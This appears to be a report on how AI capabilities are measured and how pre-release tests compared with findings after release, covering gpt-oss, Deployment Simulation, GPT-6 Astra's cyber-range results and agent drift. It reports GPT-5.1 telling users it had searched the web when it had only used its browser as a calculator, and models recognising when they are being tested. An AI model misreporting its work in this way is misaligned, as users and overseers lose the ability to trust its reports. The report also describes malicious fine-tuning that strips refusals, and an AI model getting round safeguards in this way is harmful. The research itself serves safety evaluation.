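Even a well-chosen comparison group is useful only if the test measures the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard definition: people with the same level of a trait must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A common way to model the score on item i is

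Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the expected score when the trait is at zero, λᵢ (the factor loading) is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Invariance in the strong sense requires α and λ to be the same in both groups. A weaker version requires only equal loadings.

Suppose a child's expected score on a reasoning test is 10 + 2 × ability, and a model's is 18 + 0.5 × ability because models have read many similar puzzles in training. A score of 20 then means an ability of 5 in a child and 4 in a model, while a score of 24 means 7 in a child and 12 in a model. Someone who applied the children's formula to models would overrate some and underrate others.

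To check for invariance, researchers collect answers from both groups, estimate the loadings separately and compare them. This is routine for groups of people, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what the population is for models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them were derived from a few pre-trained ones. It is also unclear whether a single model counts as one individual or a whole population, since different instructions can make it answer like different people.

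Invariance can also fail between two models. The multiple-choice test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a ten-point gain in law raises the average across all questions almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. Training a model further on legal text will raise its overall score, but nobody would conclude that its general ability had grown by that amount.

### Children and models on the same tasks

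*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI models with children. It uses data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada, who took six multiple-choice tasks: mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and feel), matrix reasoning and mental rotation. The researchers gave the same items to 19 open-weight and three commercial models, all able to process images. In English, each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

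The children's tests became adaptive after an initial period, so abler children saw harder items and their percentages aren't comparable. The researchers therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item. In the basic version of this method,

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

A child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit above it has a 73% chance.

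Tasks that were hard for children were broadly hard for models too, and the larger models matched the children more closely. But even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Compared with the children's pattern, the models were too good at vocabulary and too bad at mental rotation, where all of them scored close to chance.

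Within a task, the agreement was weaker. Correlations between an item's difficulty for children and its difficulty for models were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children, but harder for models. The hardest mathematics items for models required counting objects in a picture.

Tan and colleagues also compared wrong answers, which can differ between equally accurate test-takers. Suppose 60% of children choose the right picture, 30% choose one particular wrong picture and 5% choose each of the other two. A model could also be right 60% of the time but choose those three wrong pictures 5%, 5% and 30% of the time, respectively. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums d × ln(d/m) over the four pictures, where d is the children's share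 for each picture and m is the model's. The divergence is about 0.45 for this model and would be 0 if its shares matched the children's.

Tan and colleagues found that in mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models made errors like those of less able children, who were often younger, while large models better matched more able children. This is the study's best evidence for a parallel with development, but the other three tasks showed no such pattern. Developers train small and large models separately, so a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one. The researchers could not follow one model through its training because no prominent family of vision-language models had released intermediate checkpoints.

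Small models' scores depended heavily on the instructions. One model's vocabulary score ranged from 48.2% to 84.1% across prompts, which would have ranked it very differently among the children.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that young children can do with little or no language, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd shape out. On its 388 questions, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds, but the same model scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On the line-following questions, Gemini scored 13.2%, while GPT-5.2, which was weaker overall, scored 31.6%.

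These scores date from January 2026, and newer models may do better. The format also puts models at a disadvantage, since a child can trace the line with a finger but a model has to answer in words. When Chen and colleagues let image-generating models draw their answers on the picture, they saw promising gains on some of the hardest tasks, including visual tracking.

### Uneven profiles

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted human test batteries to score AI models on ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points for solving new problems and 4 for working memory. Both models got zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

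A model's overall score depends on how much its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) divides GPT-5's working memory score into text (100), sound (0), images (25) and combinations of these (50). The ordinary average is 43.8. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 1.9. That calculation replaces the zero with a tiny number, because an exact zero would make the result 0. Both averages are correct, but an assistant that handles only text needs just the text memory, while one that has to remember a spoken conversation needs the sound memory, where GPT-5 scored 0.

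People have uneven profiles too, but their abilities are more closely related than GPT-5.4's. A child with strong working memory usually reasons well, which is why a few subtests can stand in for many untested skills. Scored as a seven-year-old, GPT-5.4 had indices 110 points apart. A psychologist who saw only the memory subtests would have predicted a brilliant child, but the model did badly on the visual puzzles.

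Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers rely on a similar assumption. Employers test applicants for specialized skills and take it for granted that any adult can perceive, remember and communicate. With an AI system, they would need to test those basics as well.

Prunty and colleagues estimate the difficulty level at which each of 18 capabilities breaks down, using existing benchmark questions that a language model has rated for difficulty. Across six AI systems, they found larger differences between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that strengths and weaknesses are fairly consistent across models, so a tester may be able to guess from earlier models where a new one will be weak. The researchers' difficulty scale is still based on human ability, with level 1 being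 a demand that most adults could meet and level 5 one that only a small minority could.

Benchmark scores correlate across models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the common factor behind these correlations may be little more than model size and the amount of training data. A high score on one test is therefore some evidence of other abilities, but the correlations found in people are a poor guide to how strong that evidence is. A model's score on a single biology knowledge test is weaker evidence of its ability to plan laboratory work than the same score would be for a student.

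### How abilities appear during training

Training is the closest parallel to childhood. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) surveys research on how abilities form inside a model as it learns. Simple mechanisms appear first, and more complex ones build on them. For instance, "induction heads" find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They rely on another component that tracks the preceding word, so that component has to form first.

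Some of a model's abilities improve suddenly during training. In an analysis of 34 models, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same point as its induction heads formed. Models also seem to learn a new fact in two phases, quickly forming a rough internal circuit for it and then refining that circuit. Like children, they learn facts more efficiently when those facts relate to what they already know.

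Researchers disagree about whether the sudden jumps are real. Some think all-or-nothing scoring creates them. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right and its success rate on each step is p, its success rate on the whole task is p¹⁰. As p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that rate goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Kendiukhov cites other studies that found sharp jumps even with continuous measures.

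The dispute matters less for a release decision than it seems. A ten-step attack that fails at one step still fails, so the developer needs to anticipate the jump in complete successes. A score near zero on an unfinished model is weak evidence about the finished model, much as an intelligence test at age 1 is weak evidence about the same child at 17. A developer can reduce the problem by scoring each step separately and testing several checkpoints.

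A child keeps learning after every test and partly chooses the surroundings it learns from, whereas a model's training stops and its developer chooses what it learns from. The developer can also resume training from a saved checkpoint with different data, so researchers can run experiments on a model's development that nobody could run on a child's.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to models. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number but a zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They argue that test designers calibrated the questions on people, so the scoring may not carry over to models. They also argue that psychologists defined the traits by observing human lives, so a model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

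The practical worry is that a test will certify a model for abilities it lacks. Models have passed the bar exam, yet a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited cases that an AI system made up. The exam doesn't test whether candidates invent precedents, presumably because people who know enough law to pass rarely do.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, defend the use of psychometric methods. They gave four models a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon and found that the answers generally fitted together as human answers do. This is weak support for ability testing, because the questionnaire measures attitudes, the models were old, and one of them did not meet one of the criteria. The models' answers also varied so little that the researchers had to start each run with a random answer and show the model its previous answers. A model that only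 kept its answers consistent with those earlier ones would produce much the same correlations.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking hardly did. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data.

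A test designed for people may not measure the same trait in a model. This is a convincing objection to claims that a model has the intelligence of a ten-year-old, but a weaker one to tests of specific tasks. If a model breaks into a realistic network, the defenders don't need to know whether it used the same trait as a human hacker. The objection applies again when a threshold compares a model to people, such as "as capable as a graduate student", because a model can match the student's exam results without having the student's other abilities.

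### Retesting from an identical state

Every run of a model can start from a fresh copy, without fatigue or practice from earlier runs, so a tester can vary the conditions as well as repeat the test. Six conditions, such as the prompt, tools and token budget, with three settings each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a tester with enough computing power can run them all in parallel.

Being able to copy a model also lets researchers run controlled experiments. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change the order of the answers and see how the same model's results change, or give several models the same extra training on a task so that none has an advantage from familiarity. In a long simulated attack, a tester can save the whole state just before the step where the model usually fails, then restart from there a hundred times, with and without a hint.

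Testing a model only once is a choice, usually made to save money or time. Schools and courts can say they had only a few scores to work with, but a developer that holds the model's weights can rarely say the same. Outside testers have less freedom because they depend on the company to keep the same version available.

The advantage applies only within a single version of a model. A woman who takes a test at 11 and again at 77 is the same person, and her two scores are likely to be similar. A model's successor may have a different design and training data, and may share nothing with it except part of the name. The rise from 27 points for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5 is a difference between two systems, so it can't show how stable either one's abilities are. No amount of testing GPT-4 could have shown that GPT-5 would gain 7 points for solving new problems and none for long-term storage.

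### The snapshot problem

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a single test can make a temporary performance look like a lasting ability. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. To catch such cases, he proposes retesting after one, three and seven days in new sessions that retain nothing from earlier ones.

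The passage of time alone doesn't change the abilities of a model with fixed weights. If two tests start in clean sessions with the same settings, their scores come from the same distribution, whether the tests are a second or a week apart. A drop from 70% to 30% would mean something else had changed, most likely that the first session contained helpful material and the second didn't. The tester can check this in minutes by clearing the session and rerunning the test.

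The argument is much stronger for things a model learns during use. A user may teach an agent the layout of a company's files on Monday and have to teach it again in a new session on Tuesday. Reynolds measures retention by teaching a model new items, dividing its later scores by its score right after the lesson, and averaging over items and delays. This index is flawed because it ignores what the model could do before the lesson. If the model scored 30% before the lesson, 90% right after it and 30% a week later, it retained nothing, but the index gives 30/90, or 0.33. Subtracting the starting score from both later scores gives the correct result of 0/60, or 0.

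Reynolds also wants to score systems after weakening or removing supports such as long context windows and searchable databases. In one of his invented examples, two systems both score 80% with their context, but without it one falls to 20% and the other to 65%. Someone choosing a dependable assistant should prefer the second. A test of dangerous abilities, though, should use the 80% score for both, because an attacker will leave the supports switched on.

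Persistent memory would make models more like children. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may perform differently in its sixth month than on its first day, even if its weights haven't changed. With continual learning, a system updates its weights as it works, so two copies with different users would gradually become different systems. Practice effects would return, since an agent could remember the test. The delay between tests would also matter, and Reynolds's retests would measure real changes in the system.

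A tester could still copy such a system, including its memory, and test the copy a thousand times, but the results would describe only that system on that date. A company that wanted to know about the other agents its customers use would have to test a sample of them, as a psychologist samples children, and repeat the tests as the agents learn.

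## Released systems: what tests before release predicted and what was found later

After a developer releases a model, outsiders find things that the tests before release may have missed. Comparing their findings with the test results is the most direct way to judge those tests, but the records are patchy, and many compare different tests or different models.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the clearest example of a developer testing a model to help make an irreversible decision, in this case whether to publish the weights. The results contributed to the company's decision to publish. In the study, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

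In a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning, the researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology questions with a web browser and the other on 264 hacking challenges. They kept the professional-level hacking challenges for the final test.

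OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), because a new model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public.

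| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
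| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

In biology, most of gpt-oss's improvement from fine-tuning came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the model had never refused those challenges and rarely found anything useful online. The specialised training raised its score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and no other method tried added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They think needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but perhaps not a well-funded group working offline.

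Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing the frontier. Their argument about absolute risk was that fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, and o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold. This relies on an earlier judgement about o3, which also came from pre-release tests. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so fine-tuned gpt-oss may not have been far below the threshold.

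The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give the other open models, so the comparison made it look like a bigger advance than it was. That error is on the side of caution. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead in troubleshooting laboratory work, even before fine-tuning. OpenAI had built that test from procedures that experts wrote from their own experience and that weren't available online, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the lead. On that skill, at least, the release seems to have improved on what open models could already do.

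Both gpt-oss and o3 scored zero on the simulated networks, which shows that both were weak at long attacks in 2025. The test was too hard to show which was weaker.

### Where the gpt-oss estimate could be too low

The researchers say they may have underestimated the model because their training data were limited, they used simple harnesses, and they did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some scores also had margins of error several points wide.

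The simple harnesses are probably the most serious of these limits for hacking, because the model failed through general faults in carrying out long tasks. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which harnesses that track an agent's progress and divide up its tasks improved performance. A later harness might fix some of the faults that kept the 2025 score low, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo.

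A separate problem is that comparing new models with existing open models can justify a long series of small steps. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together they raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

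The gpt-oss weights have not changed since 2025, but people have found better ways to get results out of models, so the most someone could do with gpt-oss has probably risen. Other open models have also improved. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on hacking tasks, whereas the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An attacker who wanted an open model now would probably choose one newer than gpt-oss.

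This makes the release look less important in hindsight, but it is not evidence that OpenAI measured the model's limits correctly. Someone would have to fine-tune the same weights with current methods and repeat the professional challenges to check this. Reports of misuse are a poor substitute, because OpenAI has no record of what people do with their own copies.

### Predicting behaviour from old conversations

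A company that hosts its model can compare its predictions with what happens after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI presented in 2026 for making such predictions. Researchers take real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. They count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in the new replies and use that rate to predict how common it will be after release.

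OpenAI tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It looked at 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from producing banned content to deceiving users. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from standard tests were correct 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

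The strongest evidence comes from GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. They analysed the other three models afterwards, when knowing the outcome could have influenced their choices. Predicting the direction of a change is also easier than predicting its size. If a problem grows from 10 cases per 100,000 conversations to 50, a prediction of 11 still counts as correct about the direction.

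Part of the method's advantage is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When the researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it answered yes in 98.9% to 100% of standard tests, but in only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Using the simulation, the researchers also found that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web. They say the method would have caught this before release, but they made that claim in hindsight.

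Deployment Simulation measures tendencies, not capabilities. It estimates how often a model will misbehave in the kinds of conversations people were already having. Those conversations don't typically involve an attacker working for weeks to get dangerous help, so the 92% figure can't be applied to tests of hacking or biology.

The method can also miss very rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of including an example. Tasks that involve outside software are also hard to test, because an unfinished model could do real damage. OpenAI had a second model imitate the software's responses, and an automated evaluator could barely distinguish the results from real sessions.

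Outside researchers got weaker but still useful predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They could apply the same method to an open-weight model, but nobody could check the predictions against everything users later did with their copies.

### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

Months after a release, an outside organization may publish a much stronger result than any the developer reported. The new result may come from a better model, a different test, or both, and GPT-6 Astra's record includes examples of each.

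Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the threshold above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted its ability to operate a computer as a person would.

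On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of a fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that they received only this goal.

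The run times and costs below come from Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report, and the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column reverses the calculation used in the earlier table of failed attempts.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Lowest success rate still plausible |
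|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Some press reports gave a much shorter time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The fastest of twelve runs is a poor guide to how long a typical run takes, although it may matter to an attacker who can afford several runs at once.

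### What changed in the test and what changed in the model

Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12. Both the model and the network differ, so the success rates can't be compared directly. But the later model succeeded more often on a network that AISI had designed to be harder, which suggests that it was more capable.

Sol's failures are better evidence of a change in the models, because Sol and the two Astra models faced the same network. Sol's true success rate may not be zero. If it also had twelve attempts and failed them all, a rate as high as 22% would be plausible, but that is still far below the 76% and 78% in the table. The two Astra models can't be distinguished by success rate because both are at the maximum. The newer model's median run was almost three times as fast, which is a real sign of improvement,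 although the exact ratio is uncertain with only about a dozen runs each.

The main change for GPT-6 Astra between September and December was the test. If AISI tested the version that OpenAI had released, the model already had this ability on its first day, but nobody had yet shown it on this network. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it in the middle of that month. The public learned in December about this result, which existed before the release.

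None of this makes Astra's release a false negative. OpenAI had warned in advance that the model might be Critical, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI now puts both Astra models at that level. The clear mistake was AISI's forecast. According to Engadget, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

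AISI calls its findings a floor, meaning that the models can do at least this much under the test conditions. It believes that "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared" and notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so the findings don't establish an upper limit.

Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats:

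- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no other system responding to the attack.
- An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

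AISI also set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will have stricter network separation and two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

The mistake makes the successes weaker evidence about attacks from outside, but it makes Sol's failures more informative, since Sol presumably had the same head start. Similarly, a developer that wants to show a model is safe to publish has stronger evidence if the model fails when the task is easier than intended than if it fails under harder conditions.

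Evidence from real software supports AISI's general conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. Because these results didn't come from AISI's simulation, a weakness in the simulation can't explain them.

The safeguards matter because OpenAI hosts the model. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious patterns across conversations.

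An open model as capable as Astra would lack these protections. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach Astra's level in cybersecurity during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He relied on an AISI estimate that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 6 months. AISI's published range is 4 to 7 months, which would put the date between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release, if the gap stays the same.

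### An interviewing agent with changing reviewers

A hosted system can change after it is tested, even if its name stays the same. Drift is a change over time in the measured behaviour of such a system. The developer may update the model, the company using it may change the instructions, or users may start asking for different things. A score can also change because someone else has taken over the scoring.

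In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed an AI agent called Zara that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026, checking for problems such as long pauses, frozen video and badly structured conversation. The average score hardly changed, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month.

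A second regular reviewer had joined in May and scored about half of every batch from then on. He scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer, so his arrival would have lowered the average by about 0.4 even if the agent had not changed. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, nearly all of which had been hidden by the second reviewer's lower scores.

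A single correction for strictness wouldn't have worked, because the second reviewer was much harsher than the first about pauses, agreed with him about frozen video, and reported serious failures less often (2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0%). The researchers could separate the agent's performance from differences between the reviewers only because the first reviewer had scored part of every batch. Companies that use a language model as a judge can have the same problem when they switch to a new version of the model.

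Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long an evaluation stays useful. If its error variance at the start is P, unexplained changes add q to the variance each week, and a change of size D would matter to the company, then the uncertainty grows to the size of that change after

weeks = (D² − P)/q

Suppose P and q are both 0.01 and D is 0.25 standard deviations. The evaluation then lasts (0.0625 − 0.01)/0.01, or about five weeks. If only a change of 0.5 standard deviations would matter, it lasts 24 weeks. For Zara, setting D to the largest change that followed any of the firm's own updates also gave an estimate of about five weeks.

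The researchers stress that this figure is imprecise and reflects a few sudden changes. When a system changes suddenly, an earlier evaluation stays accurate until the change and may be badly wrong afterwards. Retesting after every update would catch more of these changes than retesting every five weeks, but only if the company knows about the updates, and a supplier can change a model without changing its name.

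Some of the apparent improvement may have come from a change in the mix of candidates. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% during the spring, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues, which suggests the improvement was at least partly real.

### Testing the same models every day

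Changing reviewers can't affect a test in which a program compares each answer with a fixed one. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from about a hundred everyday tasks, many involving photographs. The full set costs less than $50 to run, so the researchers can give it to models from seven companies every day. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the three best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places.

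These swaps are weak evidence that the models changed. Suppose a model's answers are random enough to give an average variance of 0.05 per question. On 102 questions, its daily score would have a standard error of √(0.05/102), or 2.2 points, and the difference between two days would typically be about 3 points by chance. Models with similar scores would regularly swap places. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run the test once a day, so they can't separate this noise from real daily changes. Running it five times on some days would show how much scores vary when the models presumably haven't changed.

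An earlier trial, from 20 to 28 July, gives a better reason to suspect drift. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance seemed to worsen within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with those changes causing the drop but doesn't prove that they did. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite a larger, slower change from 2023, when GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

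Published weights don't drift in this way, which is an advantage for anyone who needs the same model next year.

### Old results in the research literature

Test results can also circulate long after people have moved on to other models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for research that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time of each test.

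For the 12,668 papers that could be placed on the index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Some researchers had tested old models, and others had tested the cheaper version of a current one.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The tests in those papers may have been done more carefully than the rest, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were. The direction of the result is the same in either case.

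Readers can easily miss the gap between the models tested and current systems. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They imagine a 2026 study in which GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, does badly at medical diagnosis without tools or a reasoning mode. The abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper repeats the claim, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Nobody has lied, but the doctor's view of current systems is now based on that model's results.

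The audit doesn't show that these papers reached the wrong conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and a stronger model might fail the same task. They also can't say why researchers chose older models, which may have been cheaper or the only ones available when the work began.

For safety decisions, an outdated failure on a capability test is more dangerous than an outdated success, because it may lead a regulator to remove a safeguard that current models make necessary. Relying on an old success may make the regulator too cautious. Haigh advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

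### Which releases leave a record

The number of released models that turned out to be dangerous doesn't show how accurate the tests were, because it leaves out every model that a developer held back. Suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones. They release the other 74, and 2 of these turn out to be dangerous. The public sees 2 bad releases out of 74, but not the 18 false alarms or the 8 dangerous models that the test caught.

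There is also no comparison group. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the gpt-oss weights private, or how much each month of waiting would have revealed. Zhang and Esposito had the same problem on a smaller scale. Zara improved while the firm was evaluating it, but there was no unevaluated version to compare it with, so Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluations caused the improvement.

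News coverage distorts the record further. If 10 of 100 releases go wrong, and the press reports 90% of those but only 10% of the uneventful ones, readers will hear about 9 failures and 9 successes, a failure rate of 50% instead of the true 10%. Secret misuse has the opposite effect, making failures look rarer than they are. Someone who uses a downloaded model for a crime has good reason to hide it, and investigators may never learn which model was involved.

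A correct warning can look like a mistake later if people act on it. If companies follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and fix their networks, attacks with Astra-level models may do little damage, and the December result could seem exaggerated.

Fixing predictions in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, removes some of these distortions. The researchers had to count the categories where nothing happened too, and they could not change a prediction after seeing the outcome. This works for problems that are common in ordinary conversations, but for a rare catastrophe after a model's weights are released, there may be no data to check the prediction against until it is too late to use the result.

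## When one test is enough for a decision that cannot be undone

Capability tests leave some doubt about whether a model is dangerous, and the developer has to decide anyway. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the developer could learn more by waiting.

### A rule for publishing or withholding

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, both measured against keeping the weights private. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing is worth on average

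(1 − p)B − pL

This is positive when p is below B/(B + L).

Suppose publishing gains B = 1 if the model is safe and loses L = 20 if it is dangerous. The rule then allows publishing only if the probability of danger is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A developer might start at 30%, run one test that detects nine in ten dangerous models, and find nothing. The probability of danger would then be 0.3 × 0.1/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%. At 4%, publishing is worth 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16, so the rule narrowly allows it. At 5%, publishing would be worth −0.05.

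The rule compares publishing now with never publishing. Most developers can also wait.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s by studying decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined development that would destroy a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

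*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. If a planner develops the land now, it stays developed. If she leaves it alone, she can decide again in the second period, when she knows what each use is worth. Let X be the later benefit with development and Y the later benefit without it. A planner who will learn X and Y before choosing can expect E[max(X, Y)], because she will pick whichever is larger. A planner who knows only the averages can expect max(E[X], E[Y]), which is never larger than E[max(X, Y)]. The difference is the option value, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value.

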